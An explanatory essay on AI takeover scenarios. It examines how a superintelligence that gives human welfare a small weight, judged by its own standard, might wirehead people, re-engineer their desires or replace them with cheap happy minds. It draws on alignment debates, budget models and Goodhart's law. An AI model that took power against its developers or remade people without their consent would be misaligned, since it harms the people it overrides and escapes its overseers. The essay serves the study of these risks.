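# How an AI's small concern for human welfare could lead to wireheading, engineered humans or cheap happy minds

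## What it means for an AI to care about humans by its own standard

A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every task, might end up in control of the future while pursuing goals its developers never intended. Those goals might include a small welfare term, a part that assigns value to how well humans are doing, although discussions of this risk usually start from an AI with no interest in people. The AI might also measure human welfare by its own idea of what is good for people. Such an AI could hold people in a state of maximal pleasure by acting directly on their brains, which is one meaning of *wireheading*. It could also redesign people so that almost anything satisfies them, or replace them with happy minds that need less matter and energy than humans do.

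Suppose the AI devotes a billionth of its resources to human happiness and decides for itself what happiness is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of superintelligence, notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. A billionth of that output is therefore roughly twice the sunlight that now reaches the whole planet, and a superintelligence could draw on many stars. If the AI's idea of happiness matches that of humans, they could live well on this share. If the AI takes happiness to be the intensity of a certain pattern of brain activity, the same share would sustain an enormous number of brains in that state, while providing nothing else that those people cared about.

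Whether an AI cares about humans, how much it cares, and by whose standard are three separate questions. Yudkowsky's essay is about the first. He compares Earth's share of the sunlight to $77.18 out of the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, who does not send strangers $77.18 merely because he can afford to. How much the AI cares is the weight it gives human welfare against its other goals. The standard is a separate matter, since an owner who feeds a rabbit cake can care a great deal about the rabbit and still be wrong about what is good for it.

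### The exchange between Christiano and Soares

Small amounts of care matter only because sparing humans would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI could use the energy in Earth's living matter to get started faster and so reach more galaxies. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of giving AIs the goals that their developers intend), called this gain a rounding error. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself against human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so few resources at stake, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against humans would decide what happens to them.

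Soares and Christiano argued about this at length in 2023. Soares had written that a broad concern for all feeling creatures is a human value, which an AI would not acquire just by being intelligent. Christiano did not dispute that, but he disagreed with the further suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms. He argued that humans give a little weight to what weak creatures want. People who care about cows want the actual cows to get what cows want, not to be replaced with improved cow-shaped objects. He guessed that humanity would collectively give well over a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak creatures happen to exist. Since humans are the only intelligent kind of mind available to study, and they have this trait, he found it strange to be 90% confident that an AI would give such creatures less than a trillionth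 of its resources, a millionth of his figure for humanity.

Christiano had other reasons besides the single example. He argued that almost nothing selects against kindness at such low levels, that messier preferences give more chances for one part in a trillion to be kind, and that developers train AIs to imitate humans in a setting where kindness to humans is an advantage. He was impressed by one counterargument, that evolution shaped humans while they were still dumb, whereas developers keep optimising an AI as it gets smarter and might eventually train kindness out of it if kindness were a handicap. He also put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one half.

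Soares replaced Christiano's term "kindness", which he thought carried too much baggage, with *pseudokindness*, meaning some weight on the preferences of weak agents that already exist. He granted that an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to this in precisely the right way could well give present-day humans an enjoyable future, but he thought most forms of pseudokindness would not. An AI might simply grant wishes, in which case only the most careful people would survive unharmed. An AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether the baby gets to grow up. It might go by what people choose, what they say, or what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and these differ greatly.

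He also doubted that humans are pseudokind. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same money could turn the fish into creatures that understand friendship. Someone who would choose to transform the fish cares about them but would remake them by a human standard.

Christiano thought that this misdescribed ordinary people, most of whom try something else when the creatures they are trying to help hate the help. He made an exception for some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce. Respect for others' preferences normally comes with ideas of autonomy and self-determination, so he thought an AI could avoid an outcome that people regard as being as bad as death without a finished theory of what they would want on reflection. Soares replied that he was picturing creatures with inconsistent preferences rather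 than creatures that protest. They would endorse each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset.

Soares initially guessed that people would just end up dead, rather than being warped by an AI into something unrecognisable. The conversation led him to give somewhat more credit to the idea that an AI with more or less arbitrary goals would keep humans around and warp them in a direction it prefers. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this outcome, but did not know where he would settle. Christiano told another participant that he thought an AI was unlikely to be indifferent to humans, but found it entirely plausible that it would care about them in a way that conflicts with what they want.

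Soares and Christiano both thought an AI might care about humans by its own standard. Soares suggested that their disagreement depended on whether human-style care, which defers to the recipient, is a simple and natural thing for a mind to have. Christiano seemed to think it was. Soares could believe this about granting people's wishes within a budget, but was much more sceptical about doing right by them.

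In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how likely misaligned AIs would be to spare humans after taking power. He thinks keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. He puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to do this at about 85%, though that figure includes AIs that would spare humans because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them. Overall, he estimates around a 25% chance of human extinction if AIs take over.

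Greenblatt's definition of death includes changes made to people without their informed consent that they would find as bad as dying, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. He considers such motives unlikely. Together with outright wishes to kill, he gives them an 8% chance of causing many deaths, reasoning that an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. A reader who replied to his Redwood Research notes expected nearly the opposite. If an AI did take over with some human-related goals intact, the reader wrote, then 99% of the time the result would be crude simulated humans praising the AI around the clock. The reader admitted to making that number up, and Greenblatt describes his own notes as low-effort. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 99% is conditional on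 the AI having some goal about humans.

### Partly loaded values and small weights

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They object to treating alignment as a single scale on which an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is 95% nice. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight.

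Let *H* stand for everything humans value, *A* for the AI's other goals, and *w* for a small weight. An AI with fully loaded human values maximises *A* + *wH*. Once it has most of what it wants under *A*, or finds a way to promote *H* that takes few resources, it does what humans would want done, on a small scale. An AI with partly loaded values maximises *A* + *wh*, where *h* is only a part of *H*. It uses whatever resources it devotes to humans to make *h* as large as possible, and anything in *H* that lies outside *h* survives only by chance. A larger *w* leads the AI to produce more of *h* but gives it no reason to preserve the rest of *H*.

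They give the example of an AI that has every human value except the taste for novelty, and so would repeat the same best day forever. They do not expect this to happen, because engineers who could get everything else right could presumably also stop the AI and add the missing value.

They then consider the more hopeful case, in which an AI acquires a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on it. One problem is that the AI would have other preferences as well. Humans like to preserve nature, but with enough power they would probably edit it, for instance by giving anaesthetic to animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that liked to preserve humans would likewise want to change them in some ways. The phrase is also open to many interpretations. The AI could grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It could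 hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let them develop while steering them towards preferences of its own. It could decide that nearly all living things count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not forecasts. They think an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little, and they repeat this in *Its Favorite Things*, another part of the supplement.

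The list shows that an AI could care about people and still treat them horribly. It gives much weaker support to the claim that an AI that cared would probably do so, because listing bad outcomes doesn't show how likely they are. Their likelihood depends on what training tends to produce. AIs learn from human examples of helping, and Christiano's observation that these mostly involve asking the person first still has force. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that does what people mean could be built in principle, but they doubt that anyone could build one with present methods and under competitive pressure.

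### Three theories of welfare

An AI that gives some weight to human welfare needs a way to measure it. Philosophers use *welfare* and *well-being* for what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means. They usually sort theories of it into three families, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, uses the same division in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). It has critics, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive classification. An AI's standard might match none of the three families, but they are the best worked-out candidates. Philosophers have tested each with imaginary cases that are close to what a superintelligence could do.

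Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures chiefly by their duration and intensity. Roger Crisp, in his entry *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests this with a choice between eighty years of full human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster that feels some faint pleasure. If Bentham is right, a long enough oyster life must be the better one. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experience while nothing real happens, raises a different problem, because it supplies all the pleasure but leaves out most of what people want to do and be. Crisp does not think that either case refutes hedonism. But an AI with Bentham's standard would have no reason to hold back from wireheading, and if it counted pleasure wherever it occurred, it would have a reason to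 create large numbers of these oysters.

Desire theories equate welfare with getting what one wants. They owe much of their popularity to economists, who could observe people's choices but not their mental states. They can explain what is wrong with the experience machine, since a person who wants to write a great novel does not get that by hallucinating it. But in their simple form they ignore where desires come from. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the next dose satisfies. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug improves one's life. An AI with this standard would have a reason to engineer people, because it could give them desires that take almost no resources to satisfy and then satisfy them. The theory can be amended to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, so that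 a person's wish not to become an addict counts against the drug. The amendment gives less protection against an AI that can rewrite those desires too.

According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The outcome then depends on who writes the list. An AI that listed knowledge and friendship might redesign people into tireless scholars and companions against their will, or decide that simpler minds with knowledge and friendship would do as well. Philosophers have long complained that such theories are élitist, and the complaint is stronger when the list's author is not human. Yet of the three families of theory, this one also allows the best safeguard, because the list can include autonomy, which makes living by one's own judgment part of what makes a life go well. Crisp adds that a theory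 of welfare does not by itself justify imposing it on anyone, since a person can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still strictly oppose interfering with other people's lives.

These theories describe what is good for a given individual, so none of them alone implies that an AI should replace people. An AI would favor replacement only if it also summed welfare across individuals and did not care whose welfare it was. Creating new minds would not satisfy a pseudokind AI in Soares's sense, because it cares about agents that already exist.

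### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for expecting one of the three outcomes has five premises.

1. **A weak term.** A powerful AI gives human welfare some weight, small beside its other goals.
2. **The AI's own standard.** It measures welfare by its own conception of what makes a human life go well. What the humans concerned want or would accept counts only as far as that conception includes it.
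3. **Strong search.** Its optimisation strength is high: it compares a very wide range of ways to raise the score and strictly picks the best one it can afford.
4. **Wide options.** It has the technology to act directly on brains, to alter bodies and desires, and to create new minds.
5. **An extreme result.** The option that scores highest on its standard lies at an extreme that looks unnatural to humans, a tendency known as edge instantiation.

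If all five premises are true, the AI uses the resources it allots to humans on wireheaded people, engineered people or substitutes for people that need few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect the argument to fail at the first premise, because they think the AI will not care at all. Christiano disputes the second with his reply about consulting the creatures one is trying to help. A critic could also accept both and reject the third, on the view that a kind agent does not treat welfare as a quantity to maximise. The size of the weight on human welfare appears only in the first premise, so raising it from a billionth to a half while the other four stay the same would give humans much more of whatever the AI thinks is good for them.

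## How a small weight affects the way welfare is produced

A small weight on human welfare limits the resources an AI devotes to it, but does not necessarily limit the AI's optimisation strength, which is how hard it searches for the best option. So an AI that barely cares about welfare could still change people substantially, rather than leaving them roughly as they are and doing them an occasional small favour. A simple budget model shows why.

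### The budget

Suppose the AI has one unit of resources. It spends a share *y* on human welfare and the rest on its other goals, where every bit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. Let *W*(*y*) be the welfare, by the AI's own standard, that the share *y* produces, and let ε be the weight (the *w* of the earlier formula). The AI picks *y* to maximise

(1 − *y*) + ε*W*(*y*).

The AI gains by moving resources to welfare as long as ε times the extra welfare exceeds the loss to its other goals. How much it moves depends on the shape of *W*.

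If welfare is linear in spending, *W* = *ky*, then *k* is the yield, the welfare the AI would get by spending everything on it. At every level of *y*, extra spending is worth ε*k* per unit to the AI and uses resources worth 1 per unit, so the AI spends nothing when ε*k* is below 1 and everything when it is above. If returns diminish, the AI stops somewhere in between, when extra spending is worth exactly 1 per unit. For *W* = √*y*, extra spending is worth ε/(2√*y*) per unit, so the AI stops at *y* = ε²/4. For *W* = ln *y*, it is worth ε/*y*, so the AI stops at *y* = ε.

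| Welfare produced | Share the AI spends | Share when ε = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *ky* | nothing if ε*k* < 1, everything if ε*k* > 1 | nothing unless *k* exceeds 1,000 |
| √*y* | ε²/4 | one part in four million |
| ln *y* | ε | one part in a thousand |

If the resources are the Sun's output, one part in four million is about 550 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a share that small is not necessarily a hardship.

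Humans get something in the second and third cases because both curves are infinitely steep at zero, so the AI would give up other things at any rate of exchange for the first sliver of welfare. This is a property of the formulas that a real AI might not share. With ln(1 + *y*/*c*), which looks much the same but has a finite slope at zero, the share is ε − *c*, or zero if *c* is larger than ε. In general, humans get something only if the first bit of welfare is worth more to the AI than whatever it displaces.

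Diminishing returns can also disappear in practice if what counts is the welfare in the whole universe and the universe contains many other civilisations. Anything done from Earth then changes the total only slightly, and a curve is almost a straight line over a small change. This point comes from *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's essay on how hard it would be to reach a near-ideal future. In the square-root case, the AI would top up the universe's welfare to the level that a share of ε²/4 can produce, so it would add nothing if aliens already supplied that much.

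The model also assumes that the AI's other goals never saturate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers the possibility that people's self-interested wants saturate quickly, in which case someone with a weak altruistic preference that saturates slowly should give away almost everything once rich enough. Similarly, an AI that puts a small weight on welfare could still spend most of its resources on welfare. For example, an AI might have *R* units of resources, spend *s* of them on welfare, and value the result at √(*R* − *s*) + ε*s*, where ε is the weight on welfare. If ε = 0.001, it spends the first 250,000 units on its other goals and the rest on welfare, which is three quarters of the total if *R* is a million.

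Forethought does not rely heavily on this argument. Billionaires give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could yield, and the last preference to saturate might be for owning more galaxies.

### Choosing a method

Suppose the AI chooses how to produce welfare as well as how much. Each method has its own yield *k*, and a share *y* spent on it produces *W*(*ky*). For any fixed share above zero, the method with the highest yield is best, because more welfare is always better. The weight multiplies the welfare from every method equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. An AI that gives welfare a weight of one millionth ranks the methods in the same order as an AI that cares about nothing else.

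Suppose the AI's whole budget would produce 2,000 units of welfare if spent on ordinary human lives, and 200,000 if spent on brains held in constant pleasure by direct stimulation. In the straight-line case with ε = 0.001, both methods clear the threshold of 1,000, and the AI spends everything on stimulation because it produces more welfare. If the weight falls to 0.0001, the threshold rises to 10,000. Stimulation still clears it and takes the whole budget, but ordinary lives no longer do, so in this example reducing the AI's concern for welfare rules out the humane option first.

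With diminishing returns, the AI spends a smaller share of its resources on welfare. In the square-root case at ε = 0.001, it would spend 0.05% if ordinary lives were the only method, but it spends 5% once stimulation is available, because stimulation produces more welfare per unit of resources. In the logarithmic case, it spends 0.1% whether or not stimulation is available. In both cases, once stimulation is available, all of the welfare spending goes to it.

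How much this matters depends on how much the yields differ. Forethought expects the value produced per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than nearly all the others. If value also adds up linearly, the best future repeats the single most efficient arrangement as many times as possible. That arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of simple bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The evidence for fat tails is suggestive at most, and none of it measures what an AI would count as welfare. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations have fat tails, and in one survey over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

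The most important assumption concerns *k*, because the yields are scored by the AI's own standard. If that standard counts only lives that the people living them would accept, stimulating an unwilling person's brain scores close to zero, and an ordinary life can be the best option at any weight. The argument also assumes that the AI finds the top-scoring method and insists on it. An AI that accepts a good enough option might never replace ordinary lives.

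### Putting a cap on welfare

One could try to restrain the AI by limiting how much welfare it wants. Suppose that *W* stops rising at 20 units. On the invented numbers, ordinary lives reach the cap with 1% of the budget and stimulation reaches it with 0.01%. With ε = 0.001, the 20 units are worth 0.02 to the AI, so its total value is 0.99 + 0.02 = 1.01 with ordinary lives and 0.9999 + 0.02 = 1.0199 with stimulation. It picks stimulation again, this time because stimulation leaves more of the budget for its other goals. An AI with no other goals would be indifferent, since both methods reach the cap.

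In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked on a real problem of this form. He looked for the cheapest diet that met official requirements for nine nutrients, choosing among 77 foods and giving no value to taste or to nutrition beyond the requirements. His answer relied on foods such as evaporated milk and dried navy beans. Dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much, according to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), because the dieticians also cared about palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. Stigler stressed that nobody recommended his diet to anyone. He also noted that spending slightly more would buy a great deal of variety, but a calculation that gives variety no value still selects the cheapest diet.

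The cap helps humans in one respect, because switching to stimulation can never save the AI more resources than ordinary lives would have used. If keeping people as they are takes a billionth of its resources, switching saves less than a billionth, and any preference for ordinary people stronger than that would outweigh the savings. This is Christiano's argument about rounding errors applied to another setting. It is most persuasive with a cap, because without one the efficient method also lets the AI produce more welfare.

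### The cost of searching

Finding the best way to produce welfare takes effort, and a weak welfare term might not justify much of it. George Dantzig's *The Diet Problem* (1990) describes a 1947 test of his new optimisation procedure, the simplex method, on Stigler's diet data. Nine clerks with desk calculators worked for about 120 man-days and reduced the annual cost of the diet from $39.93 to $39.69. That saving would not justify the work for someone who only wanted a cheap diet. But Stigler's rough shortcut, which had come within 1% of the optimum, had already thrown out taste and variety, so less searching would have saved the clerks work without making the diet any more pleasant.

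Search also takes less effort once someone has built the tools for another purpose. Dantzig developed his method for planning in the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, when his doctor told him to lose weight, he ran it on a computer at the RAND Corporation to choose his meals from more than 500 foods. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and maximized the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus its water. The resulting menu was fairly plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar, which the data listed as containing no water. After he removed vinegar, the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. His diet mattered far less than the work the method was built for, but the search was just as strict. An AI that had developed powerful planning for its main goals could likewise apply it to a minor one with little extra effort.

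In the capped example, an AI that knew a less resource-intensive way to produce welfare existed would spend up to 0.99% of its resources to find it. A real AI would not know what a search would turn up, and if its welfare term were much weaker, it might never start searching. That could be good for humans, because they already exist and leaving them alone requires no search.

### Interference from other goals

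An AI that liked to preserve humans might also want to change them, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The budget model leaves out this possibility because it treats the AI's goals as separate.

To include this in the model, suppose the AI also has preferences about what the people it supports are like. Let *Q* be how well a method satisfies these preferences, and β their weight. For a given share, the AI now chooses the method that maximises ε*W* + β*Q*. If β is much larger than ε, *Q* largely determines that choice. So the size of the welfare weight does affect how the AI treats people here, because the smaller it is, the more easily an unrelated preference can determine what kind of people they become.

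An AI could also replace the object of its concern with something it likes better, as Soares would with his fish. In the 2023 exchange with Christiano, reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, he argued that humans as they are might never get even a millionth of an AI's resources if the AI preferred some nearby alternative. He anticipated the reply that a rich enough civilisation would copy the weaker creatures, grant the wishes of one group and remake the other, but he was sceptical of it.

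In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said he expected an AI that extended consideration to something human-like to prefer an exaggerated ideal of a human to the humans it found. For a language model, he speculated, this ideal might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. He thought that he too, on reflection, might stop giving special consideration to whoever happened to be alive in 2022. Christiano replied that most people do not think this impartially, and that he did not believe humanity would give up 99% of its kindness to existing creatures if it had time to reflect.

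All three were extrapolating from human psychology, mostly their own, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how often AIs would turn out this way. Interference can also work in people's favour. If the AI happened to prefer leaving things as it found them, *Q* would be highest for ordinary humans, and a small ε would make that preference more decisive.

### Bargaining instead of adding

So far the AI has added up its goals and maximised the total. It might instead settle conflicts between its goals by bargaining, as separate parties would. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply bargaining to the case of a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory is treated as a player, and the person's confidence in it sets its bargaining power. A player's gain is how much better it does than it would if bargaining failed.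 The outcome maximises the product of these gains, with each player's bargaining power as the exponent on its gain.

In the straight-line budget, suppose the welfare term has bargaining power *p* and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. The AI then maximises (1 − *y*)^(1 − *p*) × (*ky*)^*p*, which gives *y* = *p*. With *p* = 0.001, welfare gets 0.1% of the resources whatever the yield, whereas adding the goals up would have given it all or nothing. This guarantee depends heavily on what happens if bargaining fails. If the AI's other goals would then get everything, no split could improve on that for them, so welfare gets nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that for theories inside one person's head, there may be no fact about what would happen if bargaining failed, since the bargaining is only a metaphor.

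Bargaining can also favour a compromise that is neither side's first choice. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each side has an ideal option worth 1 to itself and 0 to the other, and a third option is worth 0.7 to each. By their formula, bargaining selects the compromise every time only if each side has at least 30% of the bargaining power. If a welfare term had a thousandth of the power, bargaining would select the compromise in about one case in 300 and the other side's ideal option in the rest.

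Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, gives a less technical version of bargaining, in which each part of a person receives resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it. He tentatively prefers bargaining to maximising a sum, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned slightly the other way in 2019. On Plant's account, parts with nothing to trade spend their own shares on whatever they think best. An AI that worked like this would reserve a budget for human welfare but still spend it on whichever method produced the most welfare. Ordinary lives would be safer only if another part of the AI, with its own bargaining power, cared about what the people themselves wanted.

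## Why the highest-scoring outcome tends to be an extreme one

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring solution to many kinds of problem lies at an extreme. He offers this as a hypothesis about advanced AIs. If it is right, an AI that always picks the method with the highest yield might not choose an ordinary good life, which would do people no harm. Researchers have proved narrower related results, but these depend heavily on their assumptions.

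### Smiling faces and flour beetles

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. He meant smiles to stand for happiness, and an AI could learn to recognise them from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would end up filling the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces.

The AI's goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible, regardless of their size. Its supply of matter is limited, so it can make more faces by making each one smaller. The count is highest when every face is the smallest size that still registers as a smile. A human head weighs about five kilograms, which is enough matter for five billion faces of a microgram each.

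Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the general point that a system maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Maximising human safety, for example, would drive human freedom to zero. This claim is stronger than saying that the word "smile" is ambiguous. An AI that picked at random among things that count as smiles might sometimes pick an ordinary smiling person, but one that looks for the highest count has a systematic reason not to.

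Russell's point applies only to variables that, when changed, raise the score or free resources that can raise it. If changing the colour of the faces does neither, the colour could end up anywhere. A variable whose best value lies in the middle, such as room temperature for an AI whose standard includes comfort, stays in the middle. So the danger to people comes from things they care about that the AI's standard omits and that compete with what it includes.

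Ruling out one bad solution tends to make another extreme one score highest. In Yudkowsky's example, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron and it floods the building, because more water scores higher under its goal. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI uses less than 50 kilograms to build machines that build more machines, and these flood the building. Even if extra water didn't raise the score, the AI might keep pouring to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

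An AI with a goal like Hibbard's could also look well behaved while it was weak. Its best method would be to make people happy in ordinary ways, so its developers would see smiling people and conclude that the goal was working. The molecular faces would become an option only once the AI had the technology to make them.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a wider class of such failures *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI meets the criteria of its goal in a way that violates what its programmers intended. In his examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Edge instantiation, which Yudkowsky regards as a special case of this, explains why an AI might choose the electrodes, because if the goal includes only pleasure,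 everything else in a person's day is an unconstrained variable.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) credits Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about such dangers and proposes a defence. The AI would learn human values statistically and judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so it would gain nothing by altering the people whose opinions count. This protects people from an AI that seeks their approval, but not from one that uses pleasure as its own standard and does not consult them.

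Selection can produce unexpected solutions without any AI. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred groups of flour beetles, favouring large groups in some lines and small groups in others. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, the large groups averaged 178 beetles and the small ones 20. In the version AI safety writers tell, the beetles selected for small groups ate one another's young, where someone might have expected them to breed less. This is plausible, since adult flour beetles do eat eggs, as *Priority determines Tribolium competitive outcome in a food-limited environment* notes, but the group sizes alone do not show how much of the difference came from cannibalism. Even if all of it did, the case would show only that selection can produce solutions nobody had in mind, not that it tends towards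 extreme ones.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that at least four mechanisms can cause this. Manheim and Garrabrant divided these mechanisms further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

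- **Regressional.** Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who in Garrabrant's example is 6′3″.
- **Extremal.** The relationship between score and goal breaks down at extreme scores. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play at all.
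- **Causal.** The score and the goal go together without the score causing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens when language models chase an imperfect score, gives the example of long answers that tend to be good because they are informative. Training a model to write longer answers then adds length without adding quality.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal exploits the score, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

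*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this classification's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of the four. Someone who faces only this effect should still choose the option with the highest score, but expect it to turn out somewhat worse than its score suggests.

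The extremal effect matters most for an AI with the power to redesign people. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of it. In one, a simplified rule fits the ordinary range well, but the terms it leaves out become important outside that range. In the other, the relationship itself changes past some boundary, as the one between height and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Direct brain stimulation looks like an example of the second version. In ordinary life people get pleasure largely from food, company, and things going well, so more pleasure is decent evidence of a better life. Once a machine can produce pleasure directly, pleasure no longer depends on any of these.

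The relationship between score and value can also fail at the extremes because of limits on what is possible. These numbers illustrate an abstract example from Garrabrant. Suppose that the scores and values of outcomes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but that no outcome can lie more than 10 units from the centre, so score² + value² is at most 100. An AI samples more and more outcomes and keeps the one with the highest score. At first, each extra point of score brings about 0.8 points of value. Value peaks at nearly 6, when the score is around 7.5. At a score of 9, no possible outcome has a value above 4.4, and the only outcome that scores 10 has a value of zero.

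In a moderate search, the correlation largely determines which outcome scores highest, but in an exhaustive search the limits of what is possible determine it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that choosing typical options avoids the extremal effect, while optimising too hard leads away from them.

### How much value a high score implies

In a simple model, the score is *S* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is an outcome's value by human standards and *X* is the error, the amount by which the score overstates that value. How much value should one expect from an outcome that scores 10?

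Suppose that the value *V* and the error *X* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they add up to a score of 10, the likelihood of a value *v* and an error of 10 − *v* is proportional to exp(−[*v*² + (10 − *v*)²]/2), which is largest at *v* = 5. An even split between value and error is about 72 billion times likelier than a score made up entirely of error. The expected value is always half the score, so here it is 5.

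Suppose instead that the error follows Student's *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom. This is also a symmetrical hump, but it is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. An error of 10 is now merely unusual, whereas a value of 5 is still about a one-in-a-million event. A score of 10 is therefore more than 36,000 times likelier to come from error alone than from an even split of 5 and 5, and the expected value drops to about 0.3. It keeps falling as the score rises, and is roughly 3/*S* at high scores.

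| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, value peaks at a score of about 3, and searching beyond that point makes things worse. An AI that took the best of a few options would do better for people than one that took the best of all of them.

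Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results for outcomes that score above a threshold. They assume that value and error are independent and that value has a finite average. If the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter, expected value returns to its overall average as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential, as with a bell curve, and value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

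"Catastrophic" here only means that optimising is no better than not optimising. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that optimisation cannot drive value towards minus infinity when value and error are independent. How bad a return to the average would be depends on which options are averaged. The average ordinary human life might be tolerable, but the average physically possible arrangement of matter contains no people.

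It's hard to say which kind of error an AI's idea of welfare would have. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that developers use to score language models' answers and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They caution that heavy tails are common in the real world and future scoring systems might have them. The models they tested were also trained to match human judgment, and an AI's own standard of welfare might not resemble their scores.

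Heavy tails do not always make optimisation harmful. Human value also has a heavy tail if it follows the fat-tailed distribution that Forethought expects. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the tails of goal and error under several distributions and finds that optimisation remains useful if the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier called the useless case weak and the harmful case strong in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024).

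### When the error depends on the value

Independence is a poor assumption for an AI that might overrate exactly those outcomes that people would hate. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. If value and error jointly follow a normal distribution, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, then the expected value at high scores is approximately the score multiplied by

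(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the factor is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value varies more than error does. This keeps the factor above zero, so value keeps rising with the score. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and value disappears among the very highest scores.

Without that assumption, the factor can be negative. Take *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, so that the error varies more than the value and tends to be large where the value is low. The factor is then −0.25, and an outcome that scores 10 has an expected value of −2.5. This can happen without a heavy tail, as long as the AI's standard differs a lot from the human one and gives the most excess credit to the outcomes people most oppose.

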